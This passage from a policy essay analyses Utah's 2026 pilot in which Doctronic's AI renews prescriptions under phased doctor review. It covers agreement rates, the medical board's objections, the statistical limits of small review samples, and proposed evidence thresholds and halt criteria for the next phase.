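This is a good reason to measure the baseline, which is often feasible. Makers of injectable medicines have done it for decades with the Knapp test, in which several people inspect the same vials many times. A machine then has to do at least as well as people on the vials that people reject at least 70 per cent of the time. For office decisions, experts could recheck a random sample without seeing the original decisions. If they found errors in 20 of 1,000 cases, the error rate would probably be between about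 1 and 3 per cent. That is precise enough to expose a system like Michigan's, but not to detect a small decline in accuracy. Measurement is also difficult where experts disagree about the right answer or the worst errors are very rare.

Conversely, a strict rule can block an overall improvement because one result gets worse. Suppose a factory inspects 10,000 vials, of which 100 are defective. The staff miss ten of those and throw away 50 good vials, while the model misses four and throws away 120. A rule that no result may get worse would reject the model because it throws away more good vials. But the model also stops six more defective vials, so it is better overall if one defective vial reaching a patient is worse than losing about 12 good ones. Most patients would surely agree that it is, unless the medicine is scarce.

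The factory may be able to avoid this choice. Many models score each vial, and the factory rejects vials that score above a threshold it sets. Engineers can raise that threshold until the model throws away 50 good vials, as the staff do, then count the defects it misses. If it still misses fewer than ten, it beats the staff however anyone weighs the two kinds of error.

When no threshold does this, someone has to decide how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce another, as in the Spanish breast-screening trial. The rail principle permits such trades, even if one group ends up worse off. To prevent that, a regulator could set minimum standards for the gravest harms and for each important group, and allow trades among the rest. The regulator should set the terms before the test, because a company that already knows its results can usually find a weighting that favours them.

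## AI prescription renewals in Utah as a test of the argument

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions and connects people with doctors. Doctronic makes a version of the carry-over argument in its application, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It believes AI can safely handle many renewals of long-term prescriptions because clinicians often renew them without speaking to the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions.

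AI prescription renewals could operate at a large scale. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) puts renewals at roughly 80 per cent of all medication activity.

### How the pilot works

Utah and Doctronic signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". The agreement suspends some licensing rules so that the company can test its system under supervision.

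A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

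The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners. The AI can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. The state later removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine that contains butalbital.

Doctors review all of the AI's renewals in the first two phases, though only afterwards in the second, and a sample of them in the third:

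| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors |

The agreement counted the first 250 patients across all the drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office now counts each group of medicines separately. A group can move to the second phase once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in it, but the office still has to approve the move.

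This is a clear improvement, because under the old rule the second phase could have opened to blood thinners after doctors had reviewed 250 prescriptions for vitamins and allergy tablets. The drug list has nine classes, so if the groups match them, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250. But a group can still mix drugs with very different risks. For example, one class includes aspirin as well as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

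The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI has to reach more than 98 per cent agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

### The first five months

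In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the fullest account of the results, warns that the sample was small.

Some reports say that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommended renewals, and others say 97 per cent. Both are correct: the first figure is the share that the first doctor agreed with, and the second is the share that at least one of two doctors agreed with. In every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would agree with 655 of them and want more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 65. A second doctor would then review those 65 and approve about 43, leaving 22 that neither doctor would renew on the information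 available.

The 91 per cent figure better indicates what would happen if one doctor handled each request. The second doctor saw only the disagreements, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two doctors each approved 91 per cent of renewals at random, 99 per cent of renewals would have at least one approval, but only 83 per cent would have two. A fair comparison would also have second doctors review a sample of the renewals that the first doctors approved. Neither the 91 per cent rate nor the rate after the second review would meet the standard the state set for Legion, although Legion's drugs are different and the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way.

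Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites the 97 per cent figure and calls the results "very reasonable". It also repeats the finding that, of the cases the AI passed to a doctor, the doctors thought it was right to do so in 69 per cent and overly cautious in the other 31 per cent. The state welcomed this caution, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

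Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. They may well have been honest and careful, but their employer benefits if the pilot advances. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient on a blood thinner about bleeding, a doctor reading the record might notice the gap but couldn't know the answer. The state has begun an independent review, which could resolve the conflict of interest, but it will fill gaps in the AI's information only if someone talks to patients again.

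After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with the doctors as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. This is reassuring about the AI and a doctor working together, but the later phases remove the doctor's check before the patient gets the drug. How often the safeguard had to act matters here, as it did with the Therac-20's interlocks. The first doctor wanted more information about one in eleven recommended renewals.

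### The medical board's demand to stop

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision. A doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

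In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gives the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He says he often finds that patients' circumstances have changed after six months.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It invites the board to examine the results and help assess future pilots. Having a doctor approve every renewal is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't support moving to the second.

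Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic had submitted a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. Renewals are a different job, because a patient who has taken a blood-pressure tablet for five years needs a doctor to notice what has changed rather than diagnose a new illness. The first phase can supply the missing data fairly safely, since doctors check each renewal, but only if the state decides beforehand what results would be good enough.

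Another objection is that automating renewals could remove an unwritten safeguard. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a visit, where they can check for other problems. An AI could make every renewal correctly and still delay the diagnosis of a patient's diabetes. Utah limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, which preserves some of these visits.

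### Whether the AI needs the patient's record

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but usually not their blood tests, diagnoses or hospital notes. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make Doctronic obtain the full health record. It set out three options:

- Require either the record or a free video appointment with a doctor before any renewal.
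- Recommend one of these to each patient, and record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office chose the second option. It argued mainly that the ordinary process often works without a full record too. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills from the pharmacy's own files. In ordinary clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after a brief look at each. A strict requirement would also shut out some of the people the pilot could help most, since by one estimate 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

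The memorandum acknowledges the weakness in this comparison. Pharmacists may know the patient, and emergency doctors can examine the patient in person. Past records are also most useful for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system handles.

The office replied that the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. This isn't entirely convincing, because the same memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. The memorandum also proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before they renew apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. The AI would ask patients on these drugs about bleeding before each renewal and refer them to a doctor if they reported any, and they would have to see a doctor after about 90 days regardless. The proposal therefore sets a lenient rule for most drugs and a strict one for some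 of the riskiest, which makes sense if Doctronic follows it.

The memorandum also dealt with accountability. Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office's FAQ now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that a licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription.

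### Changes since August

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group. The agreement's 12 months ran out in October. According to the FAQ, the office decides whether to continue the agreement, and renewal is not automatic.

Meanwhile, the state has widened what AI may do. In October, it approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne under doctors' supervision (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state also has two other new pilots, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). All three could eventually provide care without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug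 management, women's health* (2026).

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of expansion. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says that most of Doctronic's drugs are low-risk, but that approving one use of AI in healthcare quickly leads to a much larger role than people first imagined. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that AI can diagnose a rash. However, Nolla may treat only mild acne with approved creams and gels, and outside evaluators will now vet new proposals.

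### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent:

| Reviews without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | up to 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | up to 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 10 |

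Even if the AI made no serious errors in the first two phases, which cover 1,250 patients in all, that result would be consistent with a rate of 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The evidence for any single drug is much weaker. If only ten of the 250 reviews involved rivaroxaban, an AI that made serious errors in a quarter of rivaroxaban renewals would still have about a 6 per cent chance of making none in those ten.

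The state's switch from counting patients to counting prescriptions weakens the evidence a little. Doctronic reports that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If everyone renewed three drugs in the same group, 250 prescriptions would come from about 83 patients, and a mistake about one patient's kidneys could affect all three of that patient's renewals.

If the rates from the first five months held, then out of 100,000 renewals the AI recommended, a single doctor would want more information about 9,000, and two doctors would both decline to approve about 3,000. Most of these renewals would probably do no harm, because a patient with an overdue blood test is usually fine. But if one in 100 of the 3,000 led to serious harm, 30 patients would be harmed.

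In the third phase, doctors would review only 150 to 300 of those 3,000. Checking a sample is a good way to estimate the error rate, but the pharmacist or the patient would have to catch at least nine in ten errors.

Doctronic could also change the system after the tests. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it overcautious. If tuning added exactly the approvals that doctors thought the system should have given, the approval rate would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent with no added risk. But if the system also approved one in ten of the requests it had been right not to approve, there would be about 1,900 more doubtful renewals for every 100,000 requests.

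### The missing human baseline

These numbers can't show whether the AI is worse than doctors, because nobody seems to know how often ordinary renewals go wrong. The office concedes in its memorandum that there is little precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal. The medical board describes renewal as a careful reassessment, while the office describes doctors clearing a queue. Both may be right, the board about how renewals are supposed to be done and the office about how doctors actually do them. An AI that only matched doctors clearing a queue would fall short of the reassessment the board wants to protect.

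The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging and suggests that some of the 9 per cent reflects ordinary differences of opinion. But it compares the AI with doctors who were reviewing cases for a pilot, not with a tired doctor approving 40 requests after evening surgery. Utah's agreement promises "clinical equivalency" without a measured baseline, which Europe's draft "no decrease" rule for medicine factories would require if applied here.

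A fair baseline would also count the harm from late or missed renewals. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and it reports that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. An AI that makes slightly more mistakes than doctors could still prevent more harm than it causes if it reaches people who would otherwise run out of medicine. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of such benefits and had left most of those measurements for later phases.

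### Evidence for the next phase

In the second phase, the AI can send a renewal to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it. Vitamins need little evidence for this step, but blood thinners need much more. For a risky group, it would be reasonable to require:

1. A blind comparison with ordinary renewals. Independent doctors would review renewals of the same drugs by the AI and by ordinary clinics, without knowing which were which. If they wanted more information about 9 per cent of the clinics' renewals, and the state would accept up to 12 per cent from the AI, the comparison would need about 1,430 of each.
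2. At least 3,000 AI renewals without a serious error, or about 4,700 with only one. Either result would put the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The state and the medical board should define a serious error before anyone sees the results.
3. New interviews with 300 patients chosen at random. A doctor who hadn't seen the AI's notes would take each patient's history again, to find out what the AI had missed.
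4. Tests with 300 simulated patients who have a hidden danger, such as someone taking apixaban who mentions black stools only if asked. If the AI passed all of them to a doctor, it would probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar cases.
5. Ninety days of follow-up, with hospital admissions, bleeding and missed doses compared with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. This should include people who gave up on the AI partway through.
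6. A fixed version of the system. If Doctronic changed the model or made it less cautious, it would have to repeat the simulated cases and a new round of reviews before using the new version without a doctor's approval.
7. A limit on growth, such as ten times the number of renewals already tested, until the follow-up results are in.

These requirements needn't deprive anyone of medicine, because patients can keep renewing through the AI while a doctor approves each request. At two minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 100 hours. Finding enough patients on the riskier drugs may take longer, but the state could let safer groups advance in the meantime.

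The state should also decide in advance what would halt the second phase:

- A death or serious injury that independent doctors trace to a renewal they would have refused should stop renewals in that drug group until someone finds the cause. Every patient uses the same system, so it may be making the same mistake elsewhere.
- Four serious errors among the 1,000 patients should end the phase for every group. A system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would make that many only about 2 per cent of the time.
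- If the AI renews a blood thinner for a simulated patient who reports signs of bleeding, doctors should go back to approving every renewal in that group.
- The same should happen if the blind comparison, repeated during the phase, shows that the AI is worse than ordinary clinics by more than the agreed margin.
- If Doctronic changes the system without telling the state, or fails to report a known injury, the state should suspend the pilot, because it could no longer rely on the company's data.
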